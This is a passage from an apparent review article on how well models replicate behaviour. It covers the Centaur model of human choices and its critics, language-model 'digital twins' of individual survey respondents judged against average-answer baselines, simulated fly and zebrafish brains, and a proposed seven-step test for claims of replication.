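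Training on human choices also helped much less in the new experiments. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Binz and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in Minitaur, a small version of Centaur that predicts well in experiments similar to its training data but less reliably in others. It appears that a small model is enough to learn participants' habits in known experiments, while predicting choices in a new experiment relies on a larger model's general knowledge.

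### Developing theories on simulated participants

Binz and colleagues proposed using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. Namazova and colleagues think it is not yet good enough for this, since a synthetic participant has to produce behaviour of its own. In September 2026, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues reported a case in which this worked, in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Their team includes several of Centaur's makers, and Strittmatter had also worked on Namazova's critical study.

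The experiments were about choosing between two products. Each product has up to five ratings, some of which are more trustworthy than others. Jagadish and colleagues started with two well-known theories of how people decide. In "Take-The-Best", people look at the most trustworthy rating and go on to the next only if the products tie. In "Tallying", they count which product wins on more ratings. An automated system then repeated four steps 25 times:

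1. A language model designs experiments in which the two current theories predict different choices.
2. Centaur takes part in them, standing in for 25 participants at a time.
3. The system compares both theories with Centaur's choices and decides which did worse.
4. A language model rewrites the weaker theory or replaces it.

This loop used no human data. Jagadish and colleagues then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people, measuring how far each theory's predicted share of choices was from the actual share. The better theory had a mean squared error of 0.021, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points, and the other had a mean squared error of 0.034. Take-The-Best scored 0.110 and Tallying 0.161, or typical errors of 33 and 40 points. Theories that the same system had developed from people's choices scored 0.018, but they had an advantage because the system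 derived them from those ten experiments.

The better theory combines familiar ideas. People go through the ratings in order of trustworthiness and may stop at one where the products differ a lot. If no difference is large enough, they weigh all the ratings together.

Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places, but argue that their system can tolerate this because it uses Centaur only to choose between theories and to correct the weaker one. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose a product, another predicts 30%, and the true figure is 75%. A simulator that estimates 65% is wrong by 10 points but still favours the better theory. If the theories instead predicted 68% and 75%, the same estimate would favour the worse one.

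The task also suited Centaur. Psych-101 contains a simpler version of it, in which every rating is either good or bad. Participants get no feedback and each choice is independent of the last, so the task did not require Centaur to adapt, which it had failed to do in the reversal task. Jagadish and colleagues point out these advantages and recommend switching to human participants when experiments move further from the training data. It is also unclear how much Centaur contributed to the result, because the language model that wrote the theories already contained a good deal of knowledge about psychology. Running the same loop with a deliberately poor simulator would help to measure Centaur's contribution.

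### Whether prediction explains anything

Some psychologists would object to Centaur even if it behaved like a person in every experiment. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, such as a memory that fades or a process that strengthens rewarded actions, and Centaur does not. They call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

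Their best argument is that Llama would probably learn false patterns of memory as readily as real ones if someone trained it on invented data. The data could show people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling events more easily as time passes, which no serious theory of memory allows. Llama's success with real data therefore does little to explain why human memory works as it does.

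Binz and colleagues found that, in a set of economic games, the finished Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's moves but only 35% of an artificial player's. People's own predictions show a similar gap. This is evidence against the objection that Centaur would fit any behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that the same method could have produced a model of some other creature.

The missing mechanisms also affect Centaur's behaviour. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, whereas Centaur has the whole transcript available at every step. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found it recalling far too many digits and producing superhumanly fast reaction times. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) attribute this to Centaur lacking even the most basic limits of human cognition. They add that Centaur would not explain human cognition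 even if it had passed these tests.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a machine works in the same way as a person because it produces the same output. Block's lookup table is an extreme example of why this doesn't follow. To show that the fallacy applies to Centaur, they tried to match its score on the two-step task with ordinary language models that had not been trained on Psych-101 and were given only a file of information about the task's rewards. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51.

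This experiment does not support the argument well. Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, so they warn against comparing the scores too strictly. A bigger problem is that the file included information about the reward on the current trial, which a forecaster should not have before the choice. When they removed that information from the files for two of the models, the scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, almost what a coin toss would score. The ascription fallacy is still a fallacy, but this experiment did not show that Centaur's predictions are easy to match.

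Namazova and colleagues distinguish between using such a model to simulate participants and using it to explain behaviour. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists even though it does not model how a protein folds. A simulated participant could likewise be useful without explaining anything, provided that it behaved like a person. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, it would be a simulation and not an emulation.

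A good predictor can also help someone else find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this using an earlier experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what participants were doing. In its description, people chose the product with more good ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this strategy predicted choices better than the three theories from the original study, but much less well than Centaur.

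The team then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the new rule had missed. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. People evidently considered the experts' reliability even when one product had more good ratings. Binz and colleagues replaced the rule with a weighted average of the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability, which fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

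The explanation is the final rule, which anyone can read and test on new products. Centaur helped by showing that the missed choices were predictable rather than noise, and so worth explaining. Oh and Gobet recommend their small models for the same purpose, to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment a theory could predict. They trust these estimates only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

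## Language-model copies of particular people

Centaur predicts how people in general behave in an experiment. Some researchers instead use language models to copy one particular person, and often call the result a digital twin. Most of them use the same model for everyone, without further training. They collect information about the person, such as an interview, survey answers or social media posts, and put it in the prompt with an instruction to answer a new question as that person would.

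### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script about their life stories and views on society, and made up follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used survey of attitudes, and a personality questionnaire, played games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire, games and experiments, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

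The team's best-known measure allows for this inconsistency:

score = (copy's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with themselves two weeks later)

In 2024 the copies scored 85% on the GSS. The team has since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the revised version, copies made from interviews gave the participant's own answer 69.4% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time:

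69.4 / 79.5 = 0.87

Now suppose someone throws away the interviews and gives every participant whichever answer was most common in the sample. This is right 59.3% of the time:

59.3 / 79.5 = 0.75

A rule that treats everyone alike therefore scores 75%. The interview copies got halfway from that rule to the participants' own consistency:

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

Copies that knew only a participant's age, race, politics and similar details were right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than giving the common answer. Copies that had both the interview and the participant's other survey answers reached 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way. So the interviews helped the model tell people apart, but a score of 85% or 87% makes the copies sound closer to the individual than they are.

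The score can also exceed 100%. If a man answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, at random, his answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A copy that always says "yes" agrees with him 90% of the time, so it scores 90/82, or about 110%.

The score also does not show how a copy found its answers. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one scored question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no boss. Such inferences are useful, but they are easier than predicting what someone would do in a situation the interview did not cover.

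### The larger tests of 2025 and 2026

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for making and testing such copies. Over four sessions, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, abilities and economic preferences. The team tested the copies on 17 tasks it had held back: 16 classic experiments on judgement and a study of which products people would buy at various prices.

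A group at Columbia University then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each participant and their copy answered the same questions.

Two later studies used other data. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several models on Twin-2K-500 and on a survey that followed Americans through the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as the people who had written the posts.

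These studies mostly measure accuracy by how close a copy's answer is to the person's. If the answers are numbers on a scale,

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (length of the scale)

A correlation across people instead measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a question have copies that also gave higher answers. It is 1 if the copies' answers rise exactly in line with the people's, and 0 if there is no such relationship.

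Toubia and colleagues did not report this correlation or a comparison with the average answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, later calculated both for many of the same questions, and made the same comparison for the Columbia studies.

| Study | People | Task | Correlation across people | Result against baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | 17 tasks on judgement and buying | About 0.23 | Beat random guessing (71.7% against 59.2%), lost to the average answer |
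| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 | 164 outcomes in new studies | 0.20 | Just beat the same model with no personal data (74.8% against 73.4%), lost to the average answer |
| Zhang and Ma | 2,058, and 1,177 in the pandemic survey | The same 17 tasks, and attitudes during the pandemic | Mostly below 0.30 on the 17 tasks | On about half of the 17 tasks, the correlation was no higher than random answers could produce |
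| Di Cursi and colleagues | 125 | 60-question personality test | Not reported | Often no better than the same model without the posts |

Peng and colleagues say that a correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Copies made from demographic details alone reached 0.145. The team also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but the best result was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers.

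Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that a low average error is not evidence that a model is imitating the individual. Their results for openness to experience, one of five personality traits they measured, show why. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's estimates were off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the distribution in an earlier survey. But two smaller models were off by only 0.47 without seeing any posts. GPT-4's error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter. It apparently gave most people high scores, which kept its average error low because half the sample scored 4.25 or more.

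The random scores were also an easy baseline to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, drawing one at random gives an average error about 1.4 times as large as always guessing the middle score. The study's models are also old, and it reports only errors, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 at least ranked people in the right order.

### Why the average answer scores so well

Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and three models try to predict their answers:

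| Person | Real answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Accuracy | | 87% | 83% | 73% |

Model A predicts the average answer for everyone and is the most accurate, although it uses no information about any individual. Model B puts everyone in the right order, with a correlation of 1, but is less accurate because all its answers are one point too high. Model C has the right average and spread but assigns the answers to the wrong people, so its correlation is 0. A researcher who compared only the group's averages and spreads would think Model C was perfect.

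The average answer is a good prediction on questions that most people answer alike. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that copies are also most reliable on these questions, and for people whose answers follow common patterns.

Researchers can also get a misleadingly high correlation by calculating it across questions instead of across people. Almost everyone agrees more strongly with "honesty matters" than with "I enjoy paying taxes", so a model that gives everyone the same answers can still correlate quite well with each person's answers. This probably explains part of the difference between Zhang and Ma's low correlations across people and their much higher ones across questions.

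Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that had used language models in place of people. Only six compared the models' predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported the average answer as a baseline. When Ahn and colleagues tested this baseline on four public datasets, it beat the language models on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points.

This baseline has an advantage because it averages other people's answers to the same question the copy is given. For a question nobody has asked, no such average exists, and a copy might still be useful. But a claim that a model copies a particular person requires evidence that its answers reflect something about that person, and the average is the right comparison for testing that.

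The copies might also be failing because people are inconsistent. Ahn and colleagues checked this using questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average for the question + the person's general tendency + the person's own view of this question + noise

Noise, the part that changed from one occasion to the next, made up 38.8% of the variation around the average. General tendencies, such as usually choosing high numbers, made up 6.4%. The other 54.8% came from stable views on particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but disliking coriander. The copies recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of these particular views, so most of the variation they missed was stable.

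### Copies that are too alike

In the Columbia studies, the copies' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In an extreme case from Twin-2K-500, a question describes a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that itself kills 5%. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their copies did. Another experiment tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The irrelevant number did not influence the copies, because nearly 99% of them gave the correct answer, 54.

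Training can make the copies' answers more varied without making each copy more like the person it is meant to imitate. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But Ahn and colleagues found that the trained model captured less than half as much of people's views on particular questions as the untrained model did.

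### Stereotypes in place of the person

A copy can also answer like a typical member of the person's group. In the Columbia studies, copies given all 500 answers were barely more accurate than copies given only 14 demographic details (74.8% against 74.6%). The two kinds of copy also gave answers closer to each other's than to the participants'. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of stereotyping.

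The closeness is weak evidence, though, because both answers come from the same model, which has its own tendencies, while the participant's answer includes noise that no copy could predict. The correlations are more informative. In the same studies, demographic details explained 2.2% of people's deviations from the average, and the full record explained 4.4%. Copies with the full record therefore reflected only a little more than a stereotype.

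Park and colleagues tested this more directly by checking whether each copy agreed more with the person or with a second copy made only from the person's demographic details. Copies made from a short self-description agreed much more with the demographic copy, which suggests stereotyping. Those made from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic copy. Rich information can evidently overcome stereotyping, at least on GSS questions.

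### From familiar topics to new ones

Copies do much better when the test questions resemble the information the model was given about the person. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) made copies of 500 people from a long-running German survey covering work, housing, health, family and other topics. They set aside 183 randomly chosen questions for testing and used the other 766 to describe each person. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the Columbia figure. Personal information raised accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the Columbia studies.

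Because Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the questions at random, the model usually had answers on the same topic as the test question. Many questions were about people's circumstances, such as their jobs or household equipment, and one such fact often implies another. The sample also included many refugees and migrants, whose circumstances differ from other residents', which may have made people easier to tell apart. The Columbia group wrote studies on new topics, so its test is closer to a novel situation.

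The same contrast appears within a single dataset, Twin-2K-500. Ahn and colleagues found that copies captured far more of people's views on public policy than on other subjects, even though individual differences were about equally stable in both. The model had each participant's party and ideology, which predict policy views well but not much else. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that identifies what the answer to a new question might depend on, then searches the person's other answers for evidence about it. This can help only if the person has already said something relevant.

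*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) proposes a standard way to test transfer by showing the model some survey questions and withholding others. Each withheld question is related to one the model is shown, so the test would not show how a copy handles an entirely new subject.

Some apparent successes may also come from general information about psychology in the model rather than information about the person. People tend to stick with the default option. The Columbia copies showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment, but not in a new one designed to produce it. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the famous experiment.

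### Actions and changes of mind

Nearly all of these tests compare answers to questions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the original study by Park and colleagues did not test conversation with the copies, the judgement of people who know the person well, or change over time.

That study did include some actions, in the form of five games played for real money. In one, a participant decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger, and in another, whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them. On a scale from 0 to 1, here is how far each prediction was from what participants did:

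| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Copy from demographic details | 0.27 |
| Copy from interview | 0.28 |
| Copy from interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Participants' own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences between the copies were too small to distinguish from chance, so two hours of conversation did not help predict how generous or trusting someone would be. The copies also chose the most profitable option more often than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

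Writing is another kind of behaviour. *TwinVoice* (2025) tests whether a model can write as a particular person would, partly using records of real online exchanges. The leading models of 2025 did much worse than people at this.

Changes over time are harder to test. Zhang and Ma found that telling models the date of each pandemic survey and what was happening then hardly improved their predictions. This does not show that the copies cannot track change, because each one already had the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. A more informative test would be to make a copy from someone's answers in April, give it the news since then, and see whether it predicts how that person had changed by December.

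*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) tested changes of mind on a shorter timescale, using copies of 341 people who had taken part in a staged discussion task. The copies adopted other people's opinions more readily than the participants had. They were given only demographic and personality information, so copies based on richer information might do this less. The result still matters when copies talk to one another, because each change of opinion affects the next.

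### The case for using the copies anyway

Pollsters and companies often want to know what a group thinks, without needing to know which members think it. Model C in the example would meet that need. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. The system used no interviews or individual records for training, so its success supports simulating groups but not copying particular people.

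The copies' group averages can also be inaccurate. In the Columbia studies, the copies' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the participants' average. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would be as accurate. Adding more copies would not help, since they share the same bias. Park and colleagues found that their best copies ranked the effects of five experiments almost correctly, but typically made them about five times too large.

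Researchers can correct such errors by asking some real people too. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examine a method that works roughly like this:

estimate = average answer of all the copies + average of (person's answer − copy's answer) among the people asked

The second part removes the copies' shared bias. How many people this saves depends on r, the correlation across people. If there are far more copies than people asked, and the researcher gives the copies the best possible weight, the method needs only a fraction 1 − r² of the usual number. A survey that would need 1,000 people could then manage with:

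r = 0.20: 1,000 × (1 − 0.04) = 960 people
r = 0.59: 1,000 × (1 − 0.35) ≈ 650 people

Copies like Model B would be ideal for reducing the number of people needed, because they rank people correctly and their bias is easy to remove, whereas copies like Model C would not reduce it at all. Wang and colleagues found that copies could reproduce average effects while containing little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer descriptions did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

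Supporters can reply that better information about each person may close the gap, and the GSS results support this. Accuracy on the GSS rose from 60% with demographic details to 69% with an interview and 73% with an interview and survey answers. An open model that Park and colleagues also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75%, four points below people's own consistency. The richer descriptions also roughly halved several distortions, including the lack of variation. Kinzinger and Hartmann's copies also improved as they received more answers.

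But collecting more of the same information seems to bring diminishing returns. Copies given a random fifth of each interview reached 67% on the GSS, compared with 69% for copies given the whole interview. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave their models more of a person's posts, the errors did not fall consistently. Zhang and Ma predicted personality almost as well from a small set of relevant answers as from all their data.

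What researchers ask therefore matters more than how much they ask. Using people's earlier answers to the same questions, Ahn and colleagues recovered 58% of the stable individual views that the copies had mostly missed. A builder who asks enough questions could make a copy that answers most of them correctly, though partly by looking up the answers, as Block's machine does. To predict a person's view on a subject that nobody has raised with them, the builder needs other relevant information, and personality tests and life stories often contain very little of it.

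## What the cases have in common, and how a claim of replication can be tested

The table places the main cases on the scale of four claims: (1) replay, (2) one-step prediction, (3) free-running generation, and (4) novel situations and intervention. No model has reached the fourth for more than a small part of its animal's behaviour.

| Case | What its makers fitted | Hardest test | Control model | How far the evidence reaches |
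|---|---|---|---|---|
| modWorm | Nothing to behaviour, in the basic version | Crawling postures; deleting touch neurons | The same body pushed by an outside force | 3 for crawling, 4 for some deletions |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly brain | One number, to the sugar response | Switching neurons on and off in living flies | 100 brains with shuffled weights | 4, for parts of feeding and grooming |
| Pugliese and colleagues' nerve cord | Nothing; they drew unknown values at random | Activating descending neurons in headless flies | Many different random draws | 4, for a leg rhythm |
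| Eon's fly | Walking controllers, to real flies; other links by hand | A video, with no living fly for comparison | None | None of the four |
| Virtual rat | A controller, to rats' movements | New recordings; activity in rats' brains | Joint angles and similar features as predictors of brain activity | 1, for new recordings of familiar movements |
| Fly body with worm wiring | A decoder, to walking flies | Joint angles and leg coordination | None, though the model is itself deliberately wrong | 1, with the wrong animal's wiring |
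| Centaur | People's choices in 160 experiments | New experiments; playing the games itself | Llama without the extra training; altered prompts | 2, and 3 on some tasks |
| Copies of individuals | Usually nothing; personal details go in the prompt | Questions on new topics | The average answer; demographic details alone | Single answers, mostly on familiar topics |

Wang and colleagues' mouse network passed a test on new kinds of image, but it predicts neural activity rather than the mouse's behaviour, so it can't be placed on this scale.

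The weaker cases have different faults, and a test that exposes one fault can miss another. In some, the behaviour came from something other than the supposed brain. The motor controllers produced the walking in Eon's fly, the trained decoder probably produced it in the fly with worm wiring, and a hand-written rule steered Minnick and colleagues' odour-seeking fly. Centaur's one-step predictions have a similar problem, because the participant does the adapting. The test for this fault is to replace the supposed brain with something trivial and keep everything else in place.

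The virtual rat's tests and Centaur's tests on familiar experiments shared a weakness: the test material was too close to the training data. Swapping the brain would not have exposed this, and only testing in a different kind of situation would. For copies of individuals, even testing on a new topic is not enough, and researchers also have to compare the copy's answers with the average answer.

### A simulated fish whose wiring is known

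Nobody can look up the true mechanism in a living animal to check whether a model that predicts well has found it. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) avoids this problem by using an existing simulation of a zebrafish larva as the original. The simulated larva swims and turns to follow moving stripes, as real larvae do, and the researchers could inspect every connection in it.

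Researchers showed the fish four combinations of stripes moving inwards or outwards past each eye. They used recordings from three combinations to build models of 36 units in the fish's circuit, and kept the fourth for a final test. A language model wrote the models as computer code, and a search program kept developing the ones that predicted best. The best model's error on new recordings of the three familiar combinations was about a tenth that of established forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth. The model lacked most of the connections that carry visual signals to the later stage of the circuit, and relied on connections within that stage that the fish does not have.

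In a second search, Lueckmann and colleagues gave the language model a list of which units connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The best model from this search did far better on the fourth combination. It also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections, with less than a thirtieth of the first model's error.

The fourth combination differed little from the others, since it used the same stripes in the same dish. If a nearly perfect forecaster can fail there, a good score on held-out data is weak evidence of how a model will perform under conditions that differ more. The second model's success is harder to extend to real brains, because the circuit was tiny, the researchers could record every unit they wanted to model, and the wiring information contained no mistakes.

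A correct model can also fail a badly designed test. When Lueckmann and colleagues cut off the visual input to the fish's own circuit, the circuit predicted the fish's activity worse than a rule that repeated each unit's recent average. The circuit's activity died away, while the fish that produced the recordings was still watching the stripes. A test therefore has to give the model whatever the animal was sensing.

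### A test in seven steps

The following procedure would catch the faults described above. Suppose a team says that its model behaves like an adult male fruit fly.

1. State the claim and its scope. The team might mean a male on foot, fed or hungry, alone or with one other fly. That leaves out flight, and the team should say so. It should also say whether it means males in general or one particular male. A claim to have uploaded a fly leaves out nothing. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of Eon's announcement, says an uploaded fly should do everything the original could, and respond to novel situations as the original would have.

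2. Fix the repertoire. Before running the model, the team lists the acts its claim covers and the conditions under which living males do each. The list needs rare acts, because a model can match a fly's average day without ever courting. It also needs conditions under which flies hold back, such as a fed fly refusing acetic acid.

3. Run the model alone. Once it has started, it receives what a fly would sense and nothing else, with no recorded movements to follow. The team also lists everything between the brain model and the visible behaviour, and reports what those parts can do without the brain model.

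4. Freeze the model, then choose the novel situations. Someone outside the team should choose them. A rival might arrive while the fly is feeding, or the floor might tilt. If the team adjusts the model after a failure, that situation has become training data and the next test needs a new one.

5. Intervene on parts and inputs. Experimenters silence or activate the same neurons in the model and in living flies, and change what both can sense, for instance by covering one antenna. The team should commit to its predictions before anyone does the experiment on flies. A model with no parts that correspond to a fly's can take only the half of this test that concerns inputs.

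6. Run control models through the same tests, with the same body and the same links. Suitable controls include a network with shuffled wiring, a short script, and a rule that repeats the last act.

7. Compare the model with the animals' own variability. A model of males in general only has to be as close to living males as they are to one another. A model of one male has to be closer to him than other males are, and his own consistency from day to day sets the limit on how close it can get.

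The controls in step 6 determine how much a pass is worth. One can express this as a ratio:

strength of the evidence = P(pass, if the model has the fly's program) / P(pass, for the control)

If a good model would pass a test 95% of the time and a short script would pass it 90% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence for the model over the script. If the script would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and a pass is much stronger evidence. A test that is difficult to build and expensive to run can still be nearly worthless if the script usually passes too.

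None of the cases in the table has gone through all seven steps. Steps 4, 5 and 7 are expensive because they require living animals in the same situations as the model. For people, step 5 is mostly limited to changing what they see or hear.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose the model passes every one of n trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect run satisfies

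(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% after a hundred trials and 1% after three hundred. One failure among the n trials raises it to about 4.7/n.

Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, one should solve the equation exactly. For example, sugar made the proboscis extend in all five of Muñoz Arias's runs with each connectome, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% for each.

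The trials have to be independent, so three hundred frames of one walk count as one trial. Repeating a scene with different random noise gives independent trials of that scene only. For a claim about novel situations, the sample size should be the number of situations tested. Because flies vary, the testers would run the model and several flies many times in each situation, then record a single pass or failure for that situation.

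The limit also applies only to the kinds of situation the testers sampled. Suppose the model passes 240 trials in which the fly is alone and 60 in which it meets a rival. The limit on its failure rate is 1% for that mixture, but 3/60, or 5%, for rivals alone. Drug researchers make the same calculation for separate age groups and sexes, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The trials set no limit for situations the testers never tried, such as looming shadows.

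### Proposed standards

The oldest of the proposed standards is a scale of success for brain emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom set out in 2008:

| Level | What the builders have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1a | A list of the brain's parts, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | A complete three-dimensional scan |
| 2 | A database that combines the two |
| 3 | A model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as sleeping or waking states |
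| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Activity more like one particular brain's than any other's |
| 6a | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom do not count levels 1 and 2 as emulations, and they leave level 6 largely unexamined because its criteria are hard to put into practice. In the strictest version of 6a, even people who know the original could not tell whether the original or the emulation was answering them.

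The fruit fly's brain has been scanned, but the list of its parts is incomplete because nobody has measured how most of its neurons respond to input. Shiu and colleagues' model falls short of level 3 because its neurons never fire without input, so it has no sleeping or waking activity. It still provides evidence for the fourth claim as applied to parts of feeding. The levels describe how complete a copy is, while the four claims describe how severely someone has tested it. The levels help in stating a claim, but they don't include tests or pass marks.

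*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. Each species has its own version, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues would start with moving towards food and away from threats, then add skills such as finding the way back to a remembered place. They would compare the results with recordings that cover much of a species' ethogram.

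The proposal is meant to make AI more capable in the physical world, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the artificial beaver works like a beaver inside. As a test of replication, its strength is the wide range of behaviour it covers. However, it doesn't specify how closely the behaviour has to match the animal's or who judges the match, and many people who watched Eon's video would have judged that the fly passed.

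In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) recommend two sets of tests for emulations of particular people. The first compares the network's activity with the brain's, for example how regularly neurons fire and how closely they fire together. The second combines standard psychological tests of memory, language, planning and movement with questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the person's scores, not beat them, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

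Linssen and Koene also suggest running the emulation with different settings. For example, time steps that are too large can make simulated neurons fire in unison when they should not, and a run with smaller steps would reveal this. But they do not specify what results would count as passing, and they consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient".

Koene's organisation, the Carboncopies Foundation, is also building a competition for methods of reconstructing brain circuits. The foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* explains that no real brain is understood well enough to serve as an answer key, so the organisers generate virtual brain tissue with a known function and give entrants the images and recordings a laboratory might have obtained from it. One practice circuit has seven neurons and fires only when exactly one of its two inputs does. According to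 the foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*, the most important part of the score is whether the rebuilt circuit performs the original's function. Entrants also receive a list of the wiring changes that would make their circuit match the original.

The competition tests a method rather than a finished copy. This is sensible because a method that cannot recover seven known neurons should not be trusted to copy a fly's brain. Its weakness is that the virtual tissue contains the organisers' guesses about how neurons represent information, as they acknowledge. The competition was also far from ready in the summer of 2026. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Challenge Level 1* still carried an "under construction" notice in July, and in August the foundation had not yet enabled downloads of the Level 2 data.

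Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it was drafting its own framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. It does not appear to have published one since.

### Whether the inside has to match

Zador and colleagues' test measures only behaviour. The Carboncopies Foundation says this is not enough for a fly emulation, whose neurons should also fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is not performing a task. For instance, it asks whether a digital fly's internal compass, the neural activity that tracks which way the fly is facing, changes as a real fly's does.

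The best argument for judging by behaviour alone is that healthy animals can behave alike despite differences in their circuits, as the worms and crabs described earlier do. If a copy had to have the same wiring, one healthy worm would not count as a copy of another. Anyone comparing internal details would also have to choose which ones count, and nobody yet knows which ones matter. If a model does what a male fly does across the whole range its makers claimed, they have delivered what they promised, however the model works inside.

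Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, answer the point about variation by using it as the yardstick. They measure how far apart the brain activity of each pair of animals is, and how far the model's activity is from each animal's:

between animals: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of animals i and j
between model and animal: M(X_model, Xᵢ) for every animal i

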